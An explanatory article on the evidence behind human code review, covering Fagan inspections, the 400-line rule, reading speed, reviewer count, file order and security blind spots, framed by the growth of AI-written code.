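# The limits of human code review as AI writes more of the code

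## What code review is and what it is meant to catch

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a piece of software before it is accepted. Many companies and open-source projects do it in some form, and Google reviews nearly every change, however small. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks for improvements, and then approves or rejects the change. For most of the practice's history the author was a colleague, but now it is often a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs tests and submits its work with little step-by-step direction.

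### One pull request, from request to release

Suppose an online shop delivers free on orders of €50 or more, but its website charges for delivery when the order comes to exactly €50. A developer describes the fault to a coding agent. The agent finds the faulty comparison, changes "more than 50" to "50 or more", adds a test for the exact case, and tidies up a neighbouring function that works out the order total. It then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a codebase that awaits review before it can go in. (Meta calls this a diff. Elsewhere "diff" usually means the display of old and new lines that the reviewer reads.)

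Continuous integration (CI) starts at once. A server builds the software with the change and runs the automatic tests, which all pass. The reviewer, a second developer who knows the checkout code, opens the pull request and notices that the tidied function now checks the order total before subtracting vouchers. A customer with a €60 basket and a €20 voucher would pay €40 and still get free delivery, which is against the shop's rules. No test involves a voucher, so CI could not have caught this. She comments on the line, the agent corrects the function and uploads a new version, and she approves it.

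Approval is the sign-off that permits a merge. Merging, which Meta calls "landing", adds the change to the shared main version of the code. The approval records which account signed off, but not what the reviewer read. The change reaches customers with the next release, minutes or weeks later. If it then causes a problem, such as charging the wrong amount for orders, the team can revert it (undo the merge), but some of those orders will already have gone out.

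Large organisations add further approvals to this. Google describes three in a book chapter on its own practice: one from an engineer who judges the code correct and understandable, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one from someone qualified in the programming language's style. One person often gives all three, and an author who is an owner and has the style qualification needs only the first.

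Review before merging is especially important for AI-written code because the code can take effect without anyone reading it. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer about delivery charges, a person reads the answer and may doubt it. Code with the same mistake charges customers the wrong amount on every order until somebody notices. An AI agent runs its code while it works, but normally in a workspace cut off from real customers. Merging the code clears it for release to them, so the reviewer is often the last person to check it before it affects them.

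### From inspection meetings to comments in a tool

Code review began as a much more elaborate process, the formal inspections that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the early 1970s and described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). He argued that inspections saved money because fixing an error near its origin cost a tenth to a hundredth of what it cost late in the project. A good team had four members: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a specially trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. They worked through five operations.

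| Fagan's operation | What the team did | Nearest equivalent today |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Learned what the design was for (code inspections could skip this) | The author writes a description |
| Preparation | Studied the material alone, along with lists of common errors | The reviewer opens the change, usually with no separate step |
| Inspection | Met while a "reader" paraphrased every piece of logic and the moderator noted each error | Reviewers leave comments whenever they have time |
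| Rework | The designer or coder fixed every error on the list | The author uploads a new version |
| Follow-up | The moderator checked the fixes and called a full reinspection if more than 5% of the material had changed | The reviewer looks at the new version and approves |

The meeting's only purpose was to find errors, and Fagan forbade the team to look for solutions or redesign anything. For systems software, the whole process took four people about 90 to 100 person-hours, which corresponds to roughly a thousand lines at the rates in his planning table.

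Few teams could keep that up, and even getting everyone into one room was a burden. Open-source projects, whose members rarely shared a building, reviewed changes by email until the late 2000s, then began using web tools to keep track of reviews. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting practice as informal, tool-based, asynchronous and focused on changes instead of whole programs. The study covered about 9 million reviewed changes at Google. The median change touched 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed review in under four hours, most of that time presumably spent waiting. Developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing.

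Modern code review dropped the inspection meeting, along with its fixed roles, reading aloud and systematic log of error types. The biggest loss may be the moderator, a trained outsider who made sure the others had done their jobs. Now the only evidence that a review took place is normally the reviewer's own click.

### What reviewers are supposed to deliver

People most often name finding defects as the main purpose of code review. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), and 44% of each group ranked it first. Code improvement, which includes readability, consistency, and removing dead code, came close behind. Programmers also wanted reviews to suggest better solutions, help them learn from each other, and keep the team aware of changes, so that nobody could alter the product in secret.

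One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Google's own chapter on code review still ranks keeping code understandable over time above correctness, and describes the main goal of a review as getting another engineer to consent to the change.

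A reviewer's consent is a purpose of review in its own right, because it makes a second person answerable for what goes in. The argument over AI is sharpest here. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents can now find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team informed more cheaply than people can, and that human review of routine changes should stop. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. Accountability is not among his four goals of review, but it is one of the few things he leaves to people. Developers seem to feel similarly. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports from earlier research that they want AI to raise issues and flag risky changes but not to take final accountability.

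Organisations disagree about whether people must review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) note that guidelines from the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request, while the company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code. In their survey at a large software company, 71% of the 322 developers who answered the question said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Half said review had become less useful for learning new ways of coding, an early sign of the loss of shared knowledge.

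### What reviewers write about

Bacchelli and Bird also checked whether reviews did what people wanted from them. They sorted 570 comments from 200 discussion threads in Microsoft's review tool by subject. Code improvements were the most common subject, at 29%. Defects made up 14%, and most of those were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement. Five comments were about security. The defect share is probably a little low because the sample included only threads with at least two comments, so a bug report would not appear if the author fixed the bug without replying.

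Older, more formal reviews show much the same balance. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) observed nine review sessions at an engineering-software company, which produced 388 findings, and analysed 23 student reviews, which produced 371. They separated functional defects, which may make the system fail when it runs, from evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change, or less compliant with standards. Excluding false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'. The company's developers had run quick tests before each review, so the most obvious failures had already been removed.

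The larger category, which includes poor structure and confusing names, is not trivial. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment comparing two systems that did the same job. In the one with the worse structure, new features took 28% longer to add and errors took 36% longer to fix. But a confusing function name does not make software behave incorrectly, for example by charging a customer the wrong amount. Anyone relying on review to stop faulty behaviour should know that little of the discussion is about it.

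*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a two-page summary of a talk from Microsoft, reported that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 engineers about a change that had recently gone through review. Two said the comments had found a bug, and all 44 agreed that review at Google was valuable. At Google's volume of some 20,000 changes a workday, the same rate would mean about 900 bugs a day, but the sample is far too small to support that figure or to show that review catches a negligible number of bugs.

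AI may change the mix of review comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined comments by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer (a language model that comments on pull requests or, where allowed, approves them), and classed 75.9% as functional, nearly the reverse of the human ratio. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) examined about 19,000 review comments on code written by agents and found that 38.5% concerned correctness, logic and features, against 10.3% for style. The 38.5% includes requests for new features, so it is not directly comparable with the 14% at Microsoft.

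### Four numbers that people confuse

These percentages don't measure how many bugs the reviewers missed. A reviewer who found every defect, and wrote six comments about naming for each one, would also have a defect share of 14%. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, makes this objection to the Microsoft talk and adds that, with four comments per review, more than half of the reviews would have found a defect. The objection stands, although the figure would be slightly lower, at 48%, if defect comments were distributed at random.

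Four measures help describe code review clearly. Suppose a 400-line pull request contains 10 defects, and a reviewer reads it for an hour and finds 4 of them.

- The *review rate* is 400 lines per hour.
- The *defect yield*, the share of the defects present that the review finds, is 4 out of 10, or 40%.
- The *defect density*, the defects found per thousand lines reviewed, is 10.
- *Review coverage* belongs to the team, not the single review. If the team merged 50 pull requests that week and 40 of them received any review, coverage was 80%.

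A second pull request of the same length might have only 5 defects, of which the reviewer again finds 4. The density is still 10, but the yield has doubled to 80%. Nobody could tell the two reviews apart at the time. Coverage also matters, because review can't catch defects in changes that nobody reads. If the yield was 40% across the reviewed pull requests and the ten unread ones were as faulty as the rest, review caught 32% of that week's defects.

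Yield, the share of defects that a review catches, is the most important measure of a safety check and the hardest to obtain, because it depends on defects that nobody found. Fagan called it error detection efficiency and estimated it afterwards. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one program's design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing before acceptance found another 8, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, which gave a yield of 82%. The true yield was at most 82%, because the calculation leaves out any errors that had not surfaced by then. Fagan also used past yields to estimate how many errors remained. If a team's inspections usually catch half the errors and one inspection finds 10, about 10 remain. Few teams today keep the records needed for such an estimate. Experiments are needed to measure how yield falls as changes get bigger and reviewers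 read faster.

### What makes a check meaningful

The reviewer at the online shop caught the voucher mistake because she knew the rule, took the time to read a function that had supposedly only been tidied, and could withhold her approval. A meaningful check needs a reviewer who is able to notice a fault, has time to look, and has the power to stop the change. The record can still show an approval if any of these is missing.

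A reviewer's ability depends heavily on knowing the code. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 91% said unfamiliar files take them longer to review. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the third review. Fagan did not think experience was enough. He wrote that people have to learn how to find errors, and he gave his teams lists of the clues that usually reveal each type of error.

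He also insisted that managers schedule inspections like any other project work, because otherwise they would be neglected under immediate pressure. Today, reviewers mostly fit reviews in between other tasks.

A reviewer's power to block a change depends partly on the review tool's settings. Google's Chromium project merges a change only after explicit approval and automatic checks, whereas Microsoft's CodeFlow, as Sadowski and colleagues describe it, did not stop authors from submitting without approval. Fagan wanted defined exit criteria at every checkpoint, since without them a checkpoint was "too negotiable to be useful". But reviewers who can block a change may still hesitate to do so. Czerwonka and colleagues observed that people's standing in the team affects the outcome of reviews, and a junior developer may be reluctant to block a senior one. Agents could reduce that reluctance a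 little. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, and 12% disagreed.

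## How the size and speed of a review affect the defects found

The best-known rule about code review is to read no more than 400 lines at a time. It comes from a study of one development team at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. The study can't establish the rule, because nobody counted the defects that the reviewers missed, though the rule may still be sensible. Better-designed studies support reading slowly and using a second reviewer, but there is much less good evidence on the size of a review.

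### The study behind the rule

In the ten months to May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing software, before it went into the codebase. They used SmartBear's tool, which blocked unreviewed changes and recorded the lines, time and defects for each review. According to SmartBear's summary on the software site CM Crossroads, there were 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The average was therefore 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the limit SmartBear later recommended, though a few enormous changes could account for much of that average.

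Developers could log defects in the tool, but the log proved unreliable. According to Conley's blog post about the full write-up, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, SmartBear instead read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. It defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. By that definition, making a variable name clearer counts as much as fixing a wrong delivery charge.

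The sampled reviews found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. In 61% of them the reviewers found nothing, and in the rest the density ranged from 10 to 130. Reviews of under 200 lines often had several times the average density. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more than average, while above 450 lines an hour the density was below average in 87% of cases. SmartBear turned these results into three limits:

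- Read about 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400.
- Read fewer than 300 lines an hour for the best results, and fewer than 500 in any case.
- Stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at most.

The argument on CM Crossroads for limiting reviews to an hour is faulty. It derives that limit from the rules that nobody should read more than 400 lines or read faster than 400 lines an hour. But a maximum speed sets only a minimum time, so someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour obeys both rules and takes two hours. SmartBear also cites the general observation that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes, which is a better reason but needs its own evidence.

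SmartBear's later *Best Practices for Code Review* claims that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70 to 90% of the defects. The Cisco study had no way to measure this percentage, called the yield.

Other companies lost track of where the advice came from as they repeated it. Atlassian's *code review best practices* credits the discovery to Cisco and adds that reviewers find most bugs in the first 200 lines. SmartBear's published results compare small reviews with large ones, so they don't show whether reviewers find more bugs at the beginning of a change than at its end.

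### Why falling density doesn't prove falling yield

If a reviewer finds 4 defects in a 100-line change and 4 in an 800-line change, her rate falls from 40 defects per thousand lines to 5. The lower rate doesn't by itself show that she missed more defects in the larger change, because that depends on how many it contained.

| Change | Defects present | Defects found | Density (per thousand lines) | Yield |
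|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lines | 5 | 4 | 40 | 80% |
| 800 lines, as faulty per line as the first | 40 | 4 | 5 | 10% |
| 800 lines, mostly routine | 5 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The two larger changes have the same defect density, but one review was eight times as good as the other. SmartBear promotes a white paper by saying that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines. A density of 5 would look like almost zero on a scale that runs to 130.

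Cisco's reviews probably fell somewhere between the two 800-line cases. Large changes can contain a lot of repetitive or relocated code, but it would be surprising if 800 lines usually held no more defects than 100 lines. So yield probably did fall with size, but the density figures can't show by how much, or whether anything special happens at 400 lines. Very small changes also distort these figures. One defect in ten lines counts as 100 per thousand, so the highest densities will nearly always come from the smallest reviews.

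SmartBear interprets low defect density in two opposite ways. When large reviews have a low density, it concludes that the reviewers missed defects. About 15% of the Cisco reviews began with notes from the author explaining the change, and these also had very low densities, but SmartBear concludes that those authors had found the defects themselves while writing the notes. In a sample of these reviews, it saw reviewers arguing with the notes and looking at other parts of the code. Conley thought it more likely that a confident explanation makes a reviewer less inclined to disagree. Either explanation could be right, so a low density alone doesn't show whether a review succeeded.

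The result on speed has a similar weakness. Density equals the defects found per hour divided by the lines read per hour. SmartBear tells teams to expect about 15 defects an hour and reported that this figure hardly depended on anything else. If reviewers find 15 an hour whatever their speed, their density drops to the study's average of 32 defects per thousand lines at about 470 lines an hour. SmartBear reported a turning point close to that, at 450, which may be little more than a result of dividing by speed. The 87% is also less striking given that 61% of all the sampled reviews found nothing, so at least that share had below-average density.

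Fast reading may still cause reviewers to miss defects. At a steady 15 defects an hour, a reviewer who spends half the time finds half as many. But the number of defects could also affect the speed of the review, because describing and discussing each one takes time. An observational study can't easily separate these two effects.

SmartBear says that lightweight reviews find as many bugs as formal inspections in under a fifth of the time. But nobody at Cisco formally inspected the same code, so the comparison relies on earlier studies of other software.

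### Reading speed, with the missed defects counted

Unlike SmartBear, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) had a record of the defects that reviews missed. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* uses two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process. In this training method, developers write small programs, review their own work, and log every defect and the stage at which they removed it.

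Kemerer and Paulk used statistical models to separate the effect of review rate from other influences, including the developer's ability, and found that rate still mattered. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

This is the best support for any of the limits, but it is less encouraging than SmartBear's advice. The developers read at less than half of SmartBear's top speed, and they caught "more than half" of the defects, which is short of SmartBear's 70 to 90%. Like Fagan's yield at Aetna, that figure is probably a little too high, because some defects never surface. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later analysis of data from the same kind of course, reports a comparable figure for design reviews, which caught 53% of the defects that developers had introduced while designing.

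The main caveat is that these developers were checking their own work. An author knows what the code is supposed to do but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake, so a colleague's yield could be higher or lower. The developers also chose their own pace, and those who read slowly may be more careful in other ways.

Figures from ordinary projects are harder to interpret. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were later approved. A review that caught nine bugs and missed one would count towards the 54%, so the figure neither confirms nor refutes a yield of 70 to 90%.

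In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) collected NASA data on 2,529 formal inspections from 81 projects, covering requirements, designs and test plans as well as code. NASA recommended a range for the number of pages a team should cover per hour. Inspections within that range found an average of 13.8 defects, compared with 6.5 for the others. They also found more defects per page, but they took more working hours and found fewer defects per hour.

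The benefit was less clear in newer data. For inspections from 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 23 of those inspections followed the recommended pace, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed.

NASA's results seem to contradict SmartBear's advice on the time limit. Reviewers found an average of 23.6 defects in meetings of more than two hours and 7.1 in shorter ones. They also found more per page in the longer meetings, though fewer per hour. But NASA recorded only the total time, and Shull and Seaman suspected that some long meetings were several short ones added together. The figures therefore show that reviewers find more defects when they spend more time, but not that they can concentrate for three hours without a break.

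### Size on its own

The effects of size and speed are hard to separate. A reviewer who spends four times as long on an 800-line change as on a 200-line change reads both at the same rate, and might find the same share of the defects in each. The effect of size therefore depends on whether reviewers give large changes the extra time.

At Cisco, SmartBear found no clear relationship between the size of a change and how fast people read it. Different reviewers sometimes spent very different amounts of time on the same code. If neither the lines read per hour nor the defects found per hour depends on size, the defects found per line shouldn't either, yet the headline result is that they do. Both hourly rates varied so widely that a trend could have been missed, but the contradiction makes the case for a 400-line limit look weaker.

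A more recent study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects on GitHub, excluding those that changed only one file. Each additional file in a pull request reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that effect compounds, ten extra files reduce the odds by about 60%. Reviewers seem to give each file less attention in larger changes, although a file without comments may have nothing wrong with it.

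Rahman and colleagues also tried to find out whether more bugs got through. They counted a file as having had a hidden bug if the next pull request to touch it changed it in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "crash". By this measure, the share of files with hidden bugs was highest, at over 60%, in pull requests of two or three files. It was lowest, at 35.1%, in those of ten files, and was back above 59% in those of more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context.

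That would be an important exception to the advice to keep changes small, but the measure is too crude to establish it. It marked 57% of the files analyzed, and reviewers are unlikely to have missed a bug in more than half of them. Files in active development often need another fix for reasons unrelated to the last review. Size was also only weakly related to the outcome.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two older findings that point in different directions. At Microsoft, the share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files. In one open-source project, tasks that altered more files and more code led to more changes during review, so reviewers there hadn't given up on the large ones. Neither finding measures yield. Together with the GitHub data, they make it plausible that large changes are reviewed less thoroughly, but they don't establish a threshold in lines of code.

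### A second reviewer helps, but a fourth may not

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment on the number of reviewers, run at Lucent Technologies while developers were building a compiler for the company's telephone switches. Over 18 months, the developers carried out 88 inspections of code units averaging about 300 lines. Each unit was randomly assigned one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11 developers.

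Porter and colleagues had to use density because they couldn't measure yield without knowing the total number of defects. But random assignment makes density much more trustworthy. The code assigned to each size of team should be equally faulty on average, so a higher density means a higher yield. They also defined defects more strictly than SmartBear did, counting only violations of requirements or design and problems of efficiency. These made up 18% of the issues raised. Another 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% led to no change.

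Teams of two and four reviewers found equally many defects, and both found more than a single reviewer. Splitting a team of four into two separate pairs made no difference, nor did splitting a pair into two people working separately. Larger teams took significantly more working hours, so Lucent could have saved time by going from four reviewers to two, with no visible drop in the number of defects found.

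The result for single reviewers comes from only seven inspections. Porter and colleagues had promised the developers that they would drop any arrangement that put the product at risk, and they dropped single-reviewer inspections early because these found too few defects. Inspections in the first months found more defects per line than later ones, so the early timing should have raised the single reviewers' average rather than lowered it.

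Four reviewers did no better than two, which is surprising because reviewers rarely noticed the same things. Each listed suspected defects privately before the team met, and in a typical inspection no defect appeared on more than one list, so extra reviewers should have helped. Porter and colleagues thought the meetings might be the cause, because four-person teams rejected more of the suspected defects there, some of which may have been real. Today's reviews usually have no such meeting, and each comment goes straight to the author, so a third or fourth reviewer might help more now than at Lucent.

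The lack of overlap is also a reason to doubt high yields. If two reviewers each independently found 80% of the defects, about 80% of the items on one list should also be on the other. Lists with nothing in common suggest that each reviewer found only a small share of the defects, or that they were looking for very different things. Either way, one reviewer's approval leaves a lot unchecked.

NASA's data favour larger teams on total defects found, but not on defects per page or per hour. Inspections with the recommended number of participants found 14 defects on average, twice as many as the others, but Shull and Seaman found that they did worse on both rates, probably because they covered longer documents. This is the reverse of the ratio problem, because a total count favours large jobs where a density favours small ones. Lucent avoided both distortions by assigning teams at random.

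Fagan's inspection teams had four members, while the median change at Google had one reviewer, the arrangement that Lucent abandoned. Seven inspections on one project can't prove that one reviewer is not enough. Still, experiments support adding a second reviewer for important changes more strongly than they support any limit on the length of those changes.

### Looking for the effect after release

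In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined whether hurried or absent reviews let more defects through into released software. They studied four releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component, usually a directory of code, they compared the amount of review with the number of defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They controlled for other known causes of defects, such as the component's size and its earlier defects.

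One study estimated that low review coverage could add as many as two defects to a component, and low participation, such as approval without discussion, as many as five. Coverage had a statistically significant effect in only two of the four releases studied. It often varied little, because more than 95% of changes in three of the releases had been reviewed.

In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with Qt data from McIntosh and then with data from Google's Chrome browser, but could not confirm the link. For Qt 5.0, their model explained 62% of the variation in defects between components with the review measures and 61% without them. One of those measures, the number of rushed reviews (faster than 200 lines an hour), was one of the strongest predictors in Qt 5.1, but most of the review measures had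 no significant effect in Chrome. When they discussed the results with McIntosh, he said he did not believe review measures could outweigh traditional ones such as code size and earlier defects.

Krutauz and colleagues found that changes without discussion tended to involve files with many earlier defects. Such files often go on to have more defects, so poor review can seem to cause them when it only occurs in the same files. But poor review may have let through some of the earlier defects, in which case a model that controls for them will underestimate its effect. The replication removes a good piece of evidence that careful review reduces defects, but it doesn't show that careful review makes no difference.

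Project records are also a poor guide to how fast reviewers read. They show when the author uploaded a change and when someone approved it. If a reviewer approves an 800-line change five hours after it was uploaded, the review appears to have gone at a careful 160 lines an hour, even if the reviewer looked at it for five minutes. An analysis based on those times could easily miss a real effect of reading speed.

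### How much of the 400-line rule holds up

The limit on speed is the best-supported part of SmartBear's advice, though the evidence supports 200 lines an hour better than 500. That evidence comes mostly from people checking their own small programs, with some support from NASA. No comparable study supports the 400-line limit. If reviewers should read slowly and stop before they tire, a size limit does follow, but it would be lower than 400 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a one-hour session covers 200 lines, and 400 lines would take two hours, which is longer than SmartBear's own time limit.

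The claimed yield of 70 to 90% has the least support. Fagan reported 82% at Aetna, but that came from trained teams formally inspecting both design and code. For one person reading at a careful pace, a little over half is a more realistic starting point, and the yield is lower if the person hurries.

Teams can also follow the 400-line rule and gain very little. If a developer splits an 800-line change into four 200-line pull requests and the reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, every pull request is within the limit, but the reviewer is still reading 800 lines an hour. Smaller pieces may be easier to understand, and they let the reviewer take breaks, but they can also hide a defect in how the pieces fit together. The surest gain comes from spending more time on the code, which the rule doesn't require.

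## Why attention, memory and fatigue make reviewers miss defects

Reviewers need time because, to find a fault, they have to work out what the program will do when it runs, often by remembering code from another file, and compare that with what it should do. In experiments with planted defects, people often missed faults that they could find only by combining distant parts of the code. They also missed simple faults that came late in the file list or were of a kind they weren't looking for. The evidence that tiredness makes reviewers miss defects is weaker. People may also get worse at spotting defects as defects become rarer, but the evidence for this comes from research on X-rays and baggage scans.

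### What a reader has to hold in mind

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019) uses a small change to a text editor that shows how two mistakes can differ. The change lets users drag the columns of a file list into a new order. A new method takes the column's old position, then its new one. Code in another file calls this method whenever someone drags a column, but it passes the new position first. If a user drags the third column to fifth place, the program records a move from fifth to third. Each file looks fine alone, and because both positions are whole numbers, the compiler accepts them in either order.

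The new method also checks that the column numbers are within range, but the limits in that check are off by one. A careful reader can see this from the method alone. To find the swapped numbers, the reader has to notice their order in the method, remember it while reading on, and compare it with the order in the call. That takes working memory, which briefly holds a few pieces of information while a person uses them. Baum and colleagues call the swap a delocalized defect, one that is impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code.

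Some comparisons need information that isn't in the code. The reviewer at the online shop could have followed every line of the tidied function and still approved it if she hadn't known the rule about vouchers.

Reading through the whole code before studying the details seems to help reviewers. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking experiments in which people who spent longer on this first read found defects faster.

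### Memory matters, but so does the amount of code

In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, 50 developers, nearly all of them professionals, first reviewed the column change, which showed 31 lines and contained three defects. They then reviewed two larger changes to the same editor, each touching seven files. One showed 233 lines and contained 10 defects, and the other showed 490 lines and contained nine. None of the developers had worked on the editor before. After the reviews, 45 of them took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic.

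Developers with higher memory scores tended to find more of the delocalized defects, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was practically zero for other defects. Even for delocalized defects, review time mattered more than memory. Each additional defect found was associated with about 15 more minutes of review.

Developers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the larger ones. Because some defects are harder to find than others, Baum and colleagues also compared defects of the same type. In the small change, 76% of developers found the swapped numbers. The 490-line change contained two similar swaps. Among developers who reviewed that change before the other large one, 36% found one swap and 32% found the other.

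This is better evidence for keeping changes small than the Cisco study, because the researchers knew how many defects there were to find. It doesn't establish 400 lines or any other limit, and it can't fully separate the effect of size from that of complexity. It also doesn't prove that the larger changes overloaded reviewers' memories. If they had, performance should have dropped most among developers with low memory scores, and there was no clear sign of that. Some developers may just have put in less effort than the larger changes needed.

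The averages also suggest that distance alone doesn't make a defect hard to find, and that reviewers can connect two pieces of code when there is little else to read. In the small change, developers found the local defects 50% of the time and the swap more often. In the 490-line change, they found about 35% of each kind. They did worse on delocalized defects only in the 233-line change, which had the more complicated logic. There they found 21% of the delocalized defects and 41% of the local ones. The whole experiment had only six delocalized defects, so these results depend a lot on how hard each one happened to be.

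### Files at the end of the list

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically. In earlier observations summarised by Bacchelli (2022), reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list. A file's name can therefore affect how early a reviewer reads it.

In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested whether the order of files affects which defects reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five files, each about 50 lines long, without telling them that it contained two defects. One was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, although the comment above the code said they were included. The other was a missing instruction that doubled the shipping cost for British customers. About half the participants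 saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw the shipping file first and the discount file last.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount rule was statistically significant, but the difference for shipping could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues describe the first result as 64% lower odds, which later papers have repeated as "64% less likely". That overstates the drop, because odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't. The probability of finding the defect fell by about 41%.

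Reviewers kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention declines as they go through the files, or that the earlier files use up their working memory. Declining attention seems the better explanation, because each defect was visible within a single file and the two files were unrelated. Roughly three-quarters of the participants thought the position of the defects had not affected them, though each had seen only one order.

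Fregnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files listed later received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and for test files, which tend to attract fewer comments.

It is less clear that more bugs get through at the bottom of the list. Rahman and colleagues applied a crude measure of hidden bugs to GitHub projects, and by that measure 56.7% of files in first position had one, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The overall effect of position was tiny, and reviewers may not be the cause. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and files late in the alphabet may differ in other ways, such as complexity or how often they change.

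In the same data, files that later needed a fix were slightly more likely to have received comments when first reviewed, so comments aren't proof of a good review. Reviewers probably comment more on difficult code but still miss some of its bugs.

In a separate survey of 1,355 developers, *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) found that 42.4% followed alphabetical order but only 10.2% considered it optimal. Its headline figure was that 63.9% were concerned that the order might make them miss bugs. But most of those people had answered "maybe" when asked whether it had ever affected their ability to find bugs, and only about 8% of all respondents said yes.

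Many wanted tools to group related files instead. The best test of this idea so far is inconclusive. Baum and colleagues showed each developer the two larger changes, one in an order that their theory rated as better because it kept related code closer together, and the other in an order that it rated as worse. Developers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but in a group of 50 that difference could well be chance.

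### Reviewers miss what they aren't looking for

What a reviewer notices also depends on what they are thinking about. Someone focused on the structure of a change can read every line and still miss an obvious security flaw.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 participants reviewed code for managing employees' holidays. The code contained one of two security flaws, both caused by a failure to check what users typed in. For 80 participants, the flaw allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters database commands where the program expects ordinary data. Of these, 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 got code that accepted a negative number, which users could exploit to their own benefit but which didn't resemble a textbook attack. Only 14 (21%) noticed that flaw.

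Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a security flaw and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 80 people who had missed their flaw, 20 now found it. The warning helped far more with SQL injection, which 13 of 28 people found on the second look, than with the negative number, which 7 of 52 found. A warning can direct people's attention, but they still need to recognise the problem.

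Some of those 20 might have found the flaw on a second reading even without a warning. A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoided this problem by giving different participants different instructions from the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code wrote unencrypted passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, which experts have long considered insecure.

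| Instructions | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code as usual | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist matched to the code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

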